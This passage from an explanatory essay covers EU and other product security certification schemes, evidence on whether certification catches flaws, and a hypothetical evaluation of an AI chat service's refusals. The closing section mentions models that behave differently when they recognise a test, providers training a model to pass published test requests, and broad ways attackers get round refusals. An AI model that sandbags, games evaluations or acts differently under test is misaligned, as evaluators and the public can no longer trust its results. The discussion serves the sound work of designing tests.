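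Grades 4 and 5 are normally open only to two groups of products for which specialists have agreed on methods of attack: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware in a tamper-resistant case, such as payment terminals. Philippe Blot, ENISA's deputy head of certification, says in the agency's interview collection *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025) that ENISA plans to add a group for software.

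The vendor still writes the Security Target, so it can choose convenient assumptions. However, the European Commission expects the certification body to check that the assurance level suits the risks of the product's intended use. Since December 2025, an amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), has also required the public certification report to describe threats that the product does not counter, if they matter to buyers. Under this rule, a report on Windows 2000 would probably have had to mention hostile networks.

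A certificate lasts at most five years, unless the national authority approves a longer period. Certification bodies are supposed to consider the type of product when they set the period, but software can also get the full five years. According to sec-certs, the certificate for one software version of Cisco's Nexus 9000 switches runs from December 2025 to December 2030.

### Who may test and certify

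Vendors may not certify their own products. At the "substantial" assurance level, any accredited certification body, including a private company, may issue certificates. At the "high" level, the national authority is responsible for issuing them, but it can delegate the work to another body or approve that body's certificates one by one.

Laboratories and certification bodies that work at the "high" assurance level also need authorisation from the national authority. The authority interviews the laboratory's staff and reviews at least one pilot evaluation to see whether they can test a product's resistance to skilled attackers. It then specifies which types of product the laboratory may evaluate. BSI's *List of notified conformity assessment bodies (CABs)* shows that Germany had authorised three laboratories by the end of April 2025, two of them for smart cards and tamper-resistant hardware.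 Authorisation should stop a vendor from choosing a laboratory that lacks the relevant expertise, as the promoters of Iceland's medical database did. It does less to stop a competent laboratory from going easy on a client, because the laboratory knows that the authority is watching the pilot, and renewal does not require another pilot.

Countries have organised certification differently. Sweden's authority told ENISA that it would leave issuing EUCC certificates to the market. In Germany, BSI certifies products and supervises certification in separate divisions. About 20 people work on supervision.

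The Commission wanted testing and certification done by bodies that operate independently of each other, but these bodies can belong to the same group of companies. atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the group's certification body may issue certificates up to grade 4 and will work with atsec's laboratories in Sweden and Germany. A reviewer who rejects a sister company's report costs the group money, though the certification body and the laboratories may well be strict with each other.

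### Peer assessment and spot checks

Certification bodies that issue "high" certificates must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years. At least two experts from certification bodies in other member states visit the body and examine its work on at least two products. For smart cards and tamper-resistant hardware, they also visit the laboratories and question the evaluators about attack methods. They grade the faults they find, and the body must say how it will correct them.

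A committee of national authorities then gives its opinion, and ENISA publishes the assessment report. This improves on confidential supervision such as ANSSI's, because buyers will be able to learn that a certification body did poorly. The regulation sets no automatic penalty for a negative opinion, but the national authority must withdraw the authorisation of a body that no longer meets the conditions.

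Two products are a small sample for a body that certifies dozens, and the assessors know that their own employers will be assessed too. Bodies that issue only "substantial" certificates need no peer assessment. Christin Hartung-Kümmerling, who heads the BSI division that authorises laboratories, expects comparisons to be difficult because each country interprets delegation and prior approval slightly differently.

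National authorities must also check at least 4 percent of certificates each year, chosen by risk. If they chose at random, a certificate would have about an 18 percent chance of a check during its five years:

1 − 0.96<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.18

The certification body that issued the certificate carries out the random check, with help from the laboratory that did the original evaluation. This weakens the check, because that laboratory has little reason to look for its own mistakes. If the authority already suspects that a laboratory broke the rules, it can order a different one to repeat the work. The scheme would test laboratories better if authorities also used a different laboratory for the random checks, although somebody would have to pay for the second evaluation.

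### When a certified product has a flaw

Under the older schemes, a laboratory's work mostly ended with the certificate. The EUCC sets out what happens when someone reports a flaw afterwards:

1. The vendor records the report and analyses how the flaw affects the certified product. It must warn the holders of certificates for products that depend on its own, such as a card that contains its chip.
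2. The vendor works out how strong an attacker would have to be to exploit the flaw.
3. If the flaw probably affects the certificate, the vendor sends the certification body a report on the risks and possible remedies.
4. If a remedy exists, the vendor proposes it and the certification body reviews the certificate. If there is none, the certification body withdraws the certificate.
5. The certification body informs the national authority, which informs ENISA and the authorities in other member states.

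The duty to warn and the exchange between authorities address the failure that kept the ROCA warning from Estonian officials. Under the scheme, Infineon would have had to warn the holders of certificates for cards that used its chips, and the authorities could also have shared the warning with each other. But both processes start with the vendor's own analysis. Other authorities may ask whether the flaw affects more products, but they do not have to, so an official could still overlook a shared library.

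The second step also leaves a large gap. The certificate stands if only an attacker stronger than the certified grade could exploit the flaw. The vendor then only has to ensure that changes in the product's surroundings do not make the flaw easier to exploit. For a "substantial" product, this applies to every flaw that a basic attacker could not exploit. The vendor is the first to judge how strong an attacker would need to be, and a low estimate would mean more work for it.

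The regulation sets no fixed deadline for analysing or repairing a flaw. The analysis must take an "appropriate" time, and the report must follow "without undue delay". A 30-day limit for proposing a remedy applies when a product breaks the scheme's rules in some other way, but not to vulnerabilities. A vendor that neglects its duties has up to 30 days to correct this, but that limit applies to a slow analysis only if the certification body decides that the delay amounts to neglect.

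### Patches before recertification

The EUCC's main answer to the choice between a patched product and a certified one is to evaluate the vendor's patching process in advance. The laboratory checks how the vendor develops and delivers patches, and whether the product installs them as claimed. After certification, the vendor can release patches that follow this process, and has five working days to take the next step:

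| What the patch does | What the vendor must do | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only functions outside the target of evaluation | Report it to the certification body | None |
| Makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance | Send it to the laboratory for review | The certification body updates the certificate |
| Fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects | Send it to the laboratory for re-evaluation | The certification body starts to recertify the product |

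In the third case, the vendor may release the patch while the laboratory is still working. Customers can then get the fix without waiting, which neither the US Common Criteria scheme nor the CMVP allows for certified code. It is less clear whether the patched product counts as certified in the meantime, because vendors must also promise that products sold under a certificate are "strictly identical" to the one certified. Buyers legally required to use certified products would need to know whether it does.

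Fixes for less serious flaws can take longer, because the early release applies only to critical flaws. Other fixes have to go through an ordinary review. The December 2025 amendment gives a fix for an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change, which requires re-evaluation. The patching process is also optional, and a vendor that did not pay to have it evaluated has to submit an impact analysis for each change, much as under the older schemes.

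### Suspension and withdrawal

The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days while the vendor prepares a remedy. The national authority can extend the suspension to a year in total. The vendor must tell its customers and publish the reasons, apart from sensitive details. A suspended certificate remains legally valid, but the vendor must stop advertising the product as certified. Suspension lets certification bodies penalise a vendor without the disruption of withdrawing the certificate.

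ENISA's website must show whether each certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired. This partly addresses Janovsky and colleagues' complaint that buyers could not tell why a certificate had ended. However, certification bodies also withdraw a certificate when they replace it with one that expires later, so "withdrawn" may mean a serious flaw or a routine renewal. After a withdrawal, the vendor must register a flaw in a public database only if the flaw is already publicly known and the vendor has fixed it.

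ENISA also publishes the certification reports and, since the amendment, the Security Targets, at least in English. The laboratory's full evaluation technical report is still confidential.

The rules on advertising would not have prevented the confusion over the Ingenico terminal. An applicant must promise not to call its product certified before it has the certificate, but APACS never applied for one. The regulation also restricts the use of the word "certified" but not "evaluated".

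### France's 25-day evaluation

Since 2008, France has offered a first-level security certification, known as CSPN, that fixes the evaluation effort in advance, whereas a Common Criteria evaluation takes as long as the chosen requirements demand. The laboratory normally has 25 working days of one person's time, plus 10 if it has to analyse cryptography, spread over about two months.

The vendor supplies a short Security Target and the manuals, with much less design documentation than Common Criteria requires. The evaluators install the product, check that its security functions work, and spend much of their time trying to defeat them. ANSSI is the certification body, and the vendor pays the laboratory as usual.

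Under a fixed budget, laboratories cannot compete by offering to spend fewer days on an evaluation and charging less. The budget also keeps paperwork from using up the time for attacks, which Paller and Shapiro complained happened in the older evaluations. Evaluators with 25 days and no set list of tests might well have looked inside the Ingenico terminal's compartment.

But the evaluators must stop when the time runs out, even if they have not finished, so CSPN suits simple products better than large ones. It would have been a poor way to find ROCA, because that took new mathematics and a comparison of many products. A vendor can also still choose a laboratory that tests less aggressively during its 25 days. The EUCC has neither CSPN's fixed budget nor its short documents, although every EUCC evaluation must include independent tests and a vulnerability analysis. CSPN continues as a national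 scheme, and Germany, which has a similar one, recognises its certificates.

### 112 certificates

ANSSI issued the first two EUCC certificates about six weeks after the scheme began, one of them for a Thales tachograph card, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* now lists 112. At least seven certification bodies have issued one. Of the first 50 on the list, 28 are French, and 36 are for chips, smart cards and electronic passports, or the software on them.

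Private bodies already certify at both levels. ENISA reports a "substantial" certificate from a private body in Spain, and TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists a "high" certificate at grade 5, issued in August 2025 for an NXP chip.

These numbers are weak evidence of whether vendors like the scheme, because a vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate from an EU country now has no alternative. European countries could finish evaluations under their old national schemes only until late February 2026. In ENISA's interviews, Pierre-Jean Verrando, who runs the industry association for the EUCC, saw "no real difference" in policy between the new scheme and the old European agreement, and said that the real uptake was still to come. Sweden's authority also described the market as limited.

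Both expect more demand from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law that sets security requirements for most products containing software. ENISA and the Commission are testing whether an EUCC certificate could serve as proof that a product meets those requirements. If it can, many more companies will want certificates, some of them only to gain access to the market. Those companies would have the strongest reason to look for a lenient laboratory. They could look in any member state, because a certificate issued in one is valid throughout the EU.

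### Amendments and a proposed new law

The Commission amended the EUCC in December 2024, before the scheme had begun, and again a year later. By then Blot's team was working on a third amendment. Frequent changes may be reasonable, since attack methods change and the older schemes also updated their guidance. But many of the technical documents are part of the regulation, so member states must hold a formal vote to update them.

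In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law on which the EUCC is based. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) says the Act provides no mechanism for maintaining schemes, and that the EU had adopted only one of the five schemes requested under it, the EUCC. The schemes for cloud services and 5G networks were four to five years late or blocked. More than 70 percent of respondents to a public consultation were dissatisfied with how long schemes took.

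Much of the delay came from a dispute over suppliers that a foreign government could pressure. The current framework covers only technical risks, so a product can be certified regardless of which government its maker answers to. The EUCC list includes network equipment from ZTE and cameras from Hikvision, both Chinese companies. The Commission wants the new law to deal with the risk of foreign pressure separately. It lists slow procedures, unclear responsibilities and dependence on foreign suppliers as problems with European certification, but not the vendor's freedom to choose and pay its laboratory.

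## What the cases share and what thousands of certificates show

In each of the cases so far, a company with an interest in the result paid for the evaluation, so payment is an obvious possible cause when a certified product fails. But the problems arose in different places, and in six of the ten cases below, even a stricter laboratory or one that took no money from the vendor would probably have passed the product.

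| Case | Where the problem lay | Who found or reported it | Would a stricter laboratory have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 | Outside the evaluation, which assumed a friendly network | Attackers, and critics who read the Security Target | No |
| Ingenico terminal | No certification: APACS approved it on the basis of a confidential report | Criminals and Cambridge researchers | Probably |
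| IBM 4758 | Outside the boundary, in the banking software | Cambridge researchers | No |
| X9.31 with a fixed key | Inside the module, but the standard allowed it | Academic cryptographers | It might have noticed, but had no clear grounds to fail the module |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | In the standard itself | Journalists with leaked documents | No |
| YubiKey FIPS | In code for the required self-tests | Yubico | Perhaps, by examining the code |
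| ROCA | Beyond the analysis | Academics who compared millions of keys | Probably not |
| Minerva | In the card's use of unprotected functions | Academics | Probably |
| EUCLEAK | Within the analysis, but the laboratories missed it | The security company NinjaLab | Perhaps |
| OpenSSL 3.1.2 | In code that OpenSSL had corrected in newer versions before the certificate arrived | OpenSSL | No, the module was waiting for government review |

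All of these flaws were already in the products when they were certified, although a customer can also introduce a flaw later by changing a setting or installing a new version. Laboratories don't appear in the third column, partly because the flaws they find rarely become public.

### What payment explains

The conflict of interest is most plausible as an explanation for the flaws missed in the Ingenico terminal and Minerva cases. The evaluators could have seen the terminal's exposed contact and the warning about unprotected functions in the chip's documents, and a laboratory eager to find faults would probably have investigated both. The conflict may also explain why EUCLEAK was missed, since laboratories test for that kind of leak. But nobody has shown that a laboratory held back to please a client in any of these cases, and a lack of time or skill could also explain the failures.

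Payment explains much less about the other cases. NSA wrote the profile that assumed a friendly network, IBM chose what to submit, and NIST approved both random number generators. Patel adds that under the Orange Book, people were already complaining about slow evaluations and users who did not run the certified configurations. Government staff did those evaluations, so laboratory fees cannot have caused either problem.

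Payment matters most where the laboratory has discretion. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on Common Criteria and on DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. They point out that Common Criteria tells evaluators to determine whether a design covers all the security requirements accurately and completely, which leaves much room for interpretation. A laboratory that wants to keep a client can interpret this instruction in the client's favour without breaking a rule.

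### Matching certificates to known flaws

Ten failures cannot show how often certification fails, because few people write papers about certified products that worked. The best data on this come from Janovsky and colleagues, who used the software sec-certs to analyse the 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates on the official Common Criteria site.

They compared these certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists published flaws and the vendor, name and version of each affected product. The software works roughly like this:

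1. It reads the vendor, product name and version from the certificate's entry on the official site.
2. It selects database entries with the same vendor and a matching version number.
3. It compares the certificate's title with the product name in each entry, by counting how many characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other.
4. If the two are similar enough, it links the certificate to every flaw listed for that product.

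Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and found that 89 percent of the product matches were correct. This measures the method's precision, not how many matches the software missed. The software found a database entry for only 684 certificates, or 13 percent. For the rest, "no known vulnerability" may mean only that the software could not find the product.

The method can also overcount flaws. It treats the whole product as certified, so it includes flaws in features that the vendor left out of the evaluation. It links a flaw in version 5.1 to version 5.1.2, even if the vendor released 5.1.2 to fix that flaw.

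Smart cards are a larger gap. The software found only two flaws in them, ROCA and Titan, across 23 certificates in total. Card makers do not usually report flaws through the public database, so Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of the rest of their analysis. Smart cards account for 32 percent of all certificates and 72 percent of active ones at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), a later study by largely the same team. The statistics below are therefore weak evidence about the products that go through the most demanding evaluations.

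### 362 certificates with a known vulnerability

The software linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates to at least one known vulnerability. These 362 are about 7 percent of all certificates, but 53 percent of the 684 that the software could find in the database. The share of certified products that have had a published flaw is probably between these two figures. The 53 percent is probably too high because a product is more likely to have a database entry if someone has reported a flaw in it.

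The count also depends heavily on the method. In September 2022, Jančár and colleagues presented an earlier version of the analysis in which they counted 615 of 5,107 certificates as vulnerable, with about the same estimated precision.

Fifty-nine percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so a laboratory could not have found them through the search of public databases that the rules for network devices require. It could have found some by testing, but the data do not show which ones a reasonable amount of testing would have exposed.

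The other 41 percent were already public when the product received its certificate. The vendor may have fixed the flaw in the certified version, or the flaw may have been in a feature outside the target of evaluation, so the laboratory did not necessarily ignore it. The public documents often don't show which explanation applies.

The most common flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, followed by failures to check input properly. The eight most common types of flaw in a study of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products. Certification has therefore not eliminated any of the usual programming errors, though it may have made them rarer.

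Certificates rarely ended early because of a published flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 that were valid for less than a year, and only two of those had a known vulnerability.

### Do higher assurance levels help?

If more thorough evaluations make products safer, products with a higher EAL should have fewer or less serious vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, using only vulnerabilities that became public while the product's certificate was valid.

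A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same products, here by EAL and by number of vulnerabilities. The result, ρ (rho), is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. In this case ρ was −0.02, which is practically no relationship.

The correlation between EAL and the average severity of a product's vulnerabilities was ρ = −0.28, so products with higher EALs tended to have less serious flaws. If a buyer picked two vulnerable products with different EALs, the one with the higher EAL would have the lower average severity about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that both quantities roughly follow a bell curve. Janovsky and colleagues call correlations between 0.24 and 0.35 "strong", but most statisticians would call them weak or moderate.

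The severity result is also based on far fewer products, because only products with a vulnerability have an average severity. The paper does not give the number of these products, but its significance figures suggest about 200. The 2022 version of the analysis found −0.12 for the number of vulnerabilities and −0.15 for their severity, so both estimates changed considerably within about a year.

An EAL combines many separate requirements, and the researchers tested nine of these as well:

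| Requirement | ρ with number of vulnerabilities | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Which items the vendor keeps under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| How the vendor controls versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the vendor's tests | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing by the laboratory | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
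| Security objectives in the Security Target | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| Security requirements in the Security Target | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| How the vendor handles reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The last three correlations with severity are small enough that chance could explain them. Version control correlated with severity as strongly as vulnerability analysis did, yet good version control does little to make a buffer overflow less serious. More likely, well-organised vendors both reach higher assurance levels and write better software. The analysis also combines operating systems, firewalls, databases and other products, which differ in their usual EALs and in the flaws people find in them. The correlation with severity is therefore weak evidence that the evaluation itself helped.

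### What vendors did about the flaws

To see whether vendors used maintenance updates, the shorter procedure for minor changes, to fix vulnerabilities, Janovsky and colleagues read 25 update reports, each for a product in which someone had published a flaw between certification and the update. They found three practices troubling:

- One vendor changed the manual to make sure that a vulnerable feature, disabled by default, stayed disabled. The feature apparently remained in the product.
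- Another fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product was certified.
- Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation, and gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

The sample is small because few vendors update a certificate after a flaw appears. The sec-certs project's *Vulnerability analysis*, a set of published code and notes, counts about 40 certificates with both a vulnerability and a maintenance update. The other vendors may well have released patches without updating their certificates.

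In the later study, Janovsky and colleagues also saw vendors respond to a vulnerability by narrowing the certificate's scope instead of fixing the product. This can be reasonable for a part that nobody can update, such as code in read-only memory. It is harder to defend when the excluded part is central to the product. Norway's scheme, for example, certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers could not connect anything to its local network.

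A count of vulnerable certificates also understates how far one mistake can spread. In November 2023, 23 percent of smart cards with a valid certificate used at least one of the same ten chips, either directly or through another component. Because a card's evaluators can rely on the chip's certificate, they are unlikely to find a flaw that the chip's evaluators missed.

To limit this risk, the German and Dutch schemes require a fresh assessment of such components every 18 months. The researchers found that 1 percent of Dutch card certifications, 19 percent of French ones and 23 percent of German ones relied on a chip certificate that was then more than 18 months old. Some reassessments may be unpublished, so the true shares could be lower. Such differences give vendors a reason to compare schemes, but the researchers did not examine whether vendors chose a country because of them.

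### The missing comparison

All of these figures compare certified products with other certified products. Researchers would need to compare certified products with similar uncertified ones to find out whether certification improves security. In the slides, Jančár asks whether certification helps security, then openly replaces that with the easier question of whether higher assurance levels go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

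Comparing certified and uncertified products fairly would be difficult. Governments buy certified products and attackers target governments, so researchers may examine these products more closely and find more flaws in them. Large vendors are more likely to seek certificates and to publish their flaws. A simple count of flaws could therefore make certified products look worse than they are. But vendors that can afford certification can probably also afford better security engineers, which would make certification look more useful than it is.

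Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for Common Criteria or FIPS 140. The earlier cases of the YubiKey and the 2007 version of OpenSSL come close, because in each the same vendor offered a certified and an ordinary version. In both cases, the certified version had a serious flaw that the ordinary one lacked. But these cases are known only because of the flaws, so they do not show which version is usually safer.

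The closest study with a matched group is about websites. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, in *Clubbing Seals*, examined security seals, which online shops buy from companies that scan their sites for flaws. They paired 2,238 websites that had a seal with 2,238 of the same type and similar popularity that did not, and looked for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed by more than chance would explain:

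| Protection | Sites with a seal | Sites without a seal |
|---|---|---|
| Login cookies hidden from scripts | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Protection against forged form submissions | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| Protection against display inside another site | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Sites with a seal did better on the first and worse on the other two. The researchers also got permission to attack nine sites with seals and found serious flaws in seven, each within a working day.

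Researchers can also test certifiers by planting flaws on purpose. Van Goethem and colleagues built a shop with 12 known flaws and had eight seal companies scan it. The best company found five, and two found none. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, ran a similar test on six scanning services that certify online shops under the card industry's security rules. All six certified the test shop while it still had major flaws. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 percent had violations that should have disqualified them from certification.

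These results are a warning about certification that the customer pays for, but they do not apply directly to Common Criteria. The seals cost between $84 and $2,388 a year and most of the work was automatic scanning, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory spends months on one product and a government body usually reviews its work. The method would transfer well, though. A certification body could send the same product with planted flaws to several laboratories and measure how many flaws each one finds and whether the lenient ones attract more business.

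### Flaws corrected during testing

The best evidence that certification helps is the flaws that laboratories find before a product is certified. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported a NIST survey in which about half of the cryptographic modules submitted for FIPS 140 validation had security flaws. According to LinuxSecurity's *FIPS Testing Finds Lots Of Mistakes In Crypto IT*, 80 of 164 modules had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, and 88 of 332 algorithm implementations had security flaws.

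NIST's *CMVP handout* (2011) reports that by 2011 the share of modules with flaws was 61 percent, and that vendors corrected the flaws during testing. NIST's *CAVP handout* (2011) puts the share of flawed algorithm implementations at 8 percent, down from 27 percent in 2002. Vendors may have become better at implementing algorithms, or may have started running the tests themselves before the laboratories did. The laboratories that reported these flaws worked for the vendors, so payment did not stop them from finding problems and having them fixed.

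NIST concluded that, without the programme, an agency would have been more likely to buy a faulty implementation than a correct one. The figures do not support so strong a conclusion. NIST runs the programme, and the handout does not define a security flaw, so the 61 percent may include breaches of the standard that no attacker could have used. Some vendors may also have submitted unfinished modules because they expected the laboratory to find the mistakes, and would otherwise have tested more carefully themselves. But even if only a quarter of the flawed modules would have reached customers with a real weakness, testing would have kept those weaknesses from customers in about 15 percent of all modules submitted.

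Common Criteria has no comparable figures, since the US scheme had not measured its own effectiveness when GAO reviewed it in 2006. Fixes are also harder to interpret under Common Criteria, because a vendor whose product fails a test can sometimes correct the Security Target instead of the product.

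## Applying product certification to an AI model

AI model providers often claim that their models refuse dangerous requests. In principle, a laboratory could test such a claim much as it tests claims about a firewall. Common Criteria has no finished method for this yet, so the example below is hypothetical. In it, the provider of a chat service built on a large language model claims that the service does not give users practical help in making chemical weapons.

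### A Security Target for one refusal

The provider first has to decide what the target of evaluation includes. Besides the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the service has a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), filters that check requests and answers, and tools such as web search. Each can affect whether a user gets a dangerous answer. If the target excluded web search, a certified service could still find dangerous instructions online and summarise them. The banking software on the IBM 4758 was similarly outside the validated module.

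| Part of the Security Target | The provider's entry |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | The hosted service: weights, system prompt, filters and web search |
| Claim | The service gives no practical help in making any chemical on a published list of weapons agents |
| Evaluated configuration | One named version of each component, with fixed settings and an ordinary user account |
| Assumptions | The provider's staff are honest, and users cannot copy the weights or change the system prompt |
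| Not covered | Copies that customers have trained further, and products for which another company writes the system prompt |

The last entry could exclude much of the service's real use, because companies that build products on a model usually write their own instructions for it. A buyer of such a product would need a separate evaluation.

The claim also needs a definition of "practical help", with examples, that separates a recipe from school chemistry, so that two evaluators would judge the same answer the same way. It must be paired with a second claim that the service answers ordinary chemistry questions, because otherwise a service that refused everything would pass.

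The provider must then specify the attacker. Common Criteria rates an attack by adding up scores for five factors, which BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* proposes to adapt to AI. (This BSI is the British standards body, not the German agency.) For the chat service, a fairly weak attacker might look like this:

| Factor | Limit assumed for the attacker |
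|---|---|
| Time | One week |
| Expertise | Can follow published tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, but not invent new ones |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information only |
| Opportunity | One ordinary account and 5,000 requests |
| Equipment | A laptop |

### Tests that others can repeat

Even this short document would tell a buyer more than a general statement that the model is safe. It names a version, so a second laboratory could test the same one, as long as the company keeps it running. Many of the tests would be ordinary, such as checking whether the filter examines every answer and whether a user can switch it off or replace the system prompt.

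Tests of a model's refusals are harder to repeat. A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The laboratory would have to record the settings and send each request several times.

The laboratory also could not publish all its requests in advance, the way the schemes publish their tests for network devices. A firewall vendor that prepares for a test of every cipher suite will have a firewall that handles every suite correctly. But the provider of a chat service could train the model to refuse 300 published requests and leave it willing to answer an unpublished one. The laboratory could instead publish its method and keep the requests secret until it had finished testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes a related precaution. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier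 AI systems* explains that the institute works out how to get the best performance from a model on one set of tasks and scores the model on another.

### Behaviour that nobody can list

Patel doubts that the Protection Profile approach can handle such products at all. A profile is precise because it consists of lists, and evaluators test each entry in turn. The behaviour of an AI component is "a learned function, not a list", and a profile's writers cannot specify its typical failures before people discover them. Patel thinks it is unclear what a security requirement for such a component should assert.

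The chat service shows the difficulty, because there are unlimited ways to ask about even a finite list of chemicals. A user can write in another language, present the request as part of a novel, or spread it over a dozen harmless-looking questions. If the service refuses one wording, the evaluator learns little about how it would respond to another.

This rules out exhaustive testing, but not necessarily certification. Evaluators already accept statistical evidence for the entropy sources in network devices. A draft international standard, ELOT's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, describes statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. A requirement for the chat service could set a maximum failure rate. The main problem would then be the number of tests needed to show that the rate is low.

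### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose that the laboratory takes a random sample of 300 requests that real users have made for help with the listed chemicals, and the service refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of this result is:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent:

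*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

If a model gives no dangerous answers to 300 test requests, the laboratory can conclude only that the failure rate for such requests is probably below about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, 10 million such requests from users would produce 100,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to show that.

For larger samples with no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests:

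| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

Software can easily send 30,000 requests, but a person or a model must judge the answers. AISI uses language models to grade answers against experts' instructions, and calibrates these graders with scores from human experts. Grading mistakes weaken the result. If the grader misses one dangerous answer in five, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers after 300 clean tests rises from 1 percent to about 1.2 percent.

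Repeated attempts are a larger problem. A service with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 tests. If the provider can try five times with fresh requests, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 22 percent, even if the service hasn't changed between attempts. The certification report would therefore have to list every attempt, including those at other laboratories.

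### Attackers choose their requests

These limits apply to ordinary requests. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds:

1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.63

The Security Target allows the attacker 5,000 requests. Even a failure rate of 0.01 percent, which 30,000 tests without a failure could not rule out, would give that attacker about a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

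Attackers also learn from their failures and share what works. A wording that never appears in 30,000 ordinary requests may become common the day after somebody posts it online, and the service may then fail on almost every request that uses it. A random sample can therefore support a claim about ordinary users, but a claim about attackers needs a vulnerability analysis, in which skilled people try to get round the safeguards.

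The results of such an analysis are hard to turn into a failure rate. AISI uses experts for this kind of probing, but notes that they cover fewer subjects than automated tests do and usually try each scenario only once.

The search for known weaknesses, a routine step for a firewall, is also much larger for an AI model. BSI's proposal counts about 2,750 research papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" (inputs designed to fool a model) in the title, and only 57 with "buffer overflow". The comparison exaggerates the difference, because people report most buffer overflows in vulnerability databases, not research papers. But an evaluator with a few months for the whole job still can't read 2,750 papers.

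The proposed solution is to discard attacks that need more skill or knowledge than the assumed attacker has. For a low-risk product, the laboratory would consider only attacks that need little or no knowledge of the model. For a self-driving car, it would assume that the attacker knows the training data, the model's design and its defences. The proposal covers image recognition, where an attack might be a sticker that makes a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A version for the chat service would need different examples but could use the same five factors.

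### A model that recognises the test

The laboratory also has to consider that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A model does not need a special test mode for this, as OpenSSL's random number generator did in 2007. It might detect a test from artificial wording or an unusually neat series of questions, even if nobody intended this.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that a model's behaviour can vary greatly with the context in which people use it. Tests that only send requests and read the answers cannot cover every context. They want outside evaluators to be able to examine the model's internal workings as well, which may reveal a harmful capability that the model does not display during the test. They distinguish four levels of access:

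- **Black-box:** the evaluator sees only requests and answers.
- **Grey-box:** the evaluator also sees some internal data, such as the activity of parts of the network.
- **De facto white-box:** the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it.
- **White-box:** the evaluator has full access.

The higher levels of access resemble the source code access that a laboratory gets at EAL4, but they are less informative. An experienced programmer can read source code, whereas even the developers of AI models have limited insight into how their models work, as Tlaie and Farrell concede. Access also creates a risk that someone steals the model. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's premises but don't consider this feasible at present, so they discuss ways to make remote access safer.

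Their paper argues for access and does not measure how often models change their behaviour under test. A laboratory could look for such a change by mixing its requests into ordinary traffic and comparing the results with those of the formal test. To make tests more realistic, AISI similarly suggests taking requests from recorded conversations with the kind of user the test is meant to represent.

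### What counts as a new version

Patel points out that an AI component's version changes whenever its weights do. If a product has weekly or daily releases, newer versions replace the one being tested long before an evaluation of several months ends. AI companies also replace whole models quickly. OpenAI published its safety report on o1 in December 2024 and its report on o3-mini in January 2025. A certificate that took 19 months, as OpenSSL's FIPS 140-3 certificate did, would be useless for products like these.

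Testing alone can be much faster. AISI, writing before February 2025, planned three tiers of tests. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with some manual work would take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests would take several weeks. Worrying results in one tier would trigger the next. But AISI thought the science "too nascent" for certification, so these times apply to tests meant to inform decisions, not to assure the public that a model is safe.

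The scheme would need a rule for which changes require new tests. The strictest would count any change inside the boundary that could alter an answer. This is the right starting point for the chat service, though the amount of retesting could depend on the change:

| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | Treat as a new version and repeat the whole evaluation |
| New tool, or room for much longer conversations | Repeat the refusal tests and the vulnerability analysis |
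| Edited system prompt, filter or sampling settings | Repeat the automated refusal tests |
| New page design or billing system | No new tests, after a check that it cannot affect answers |
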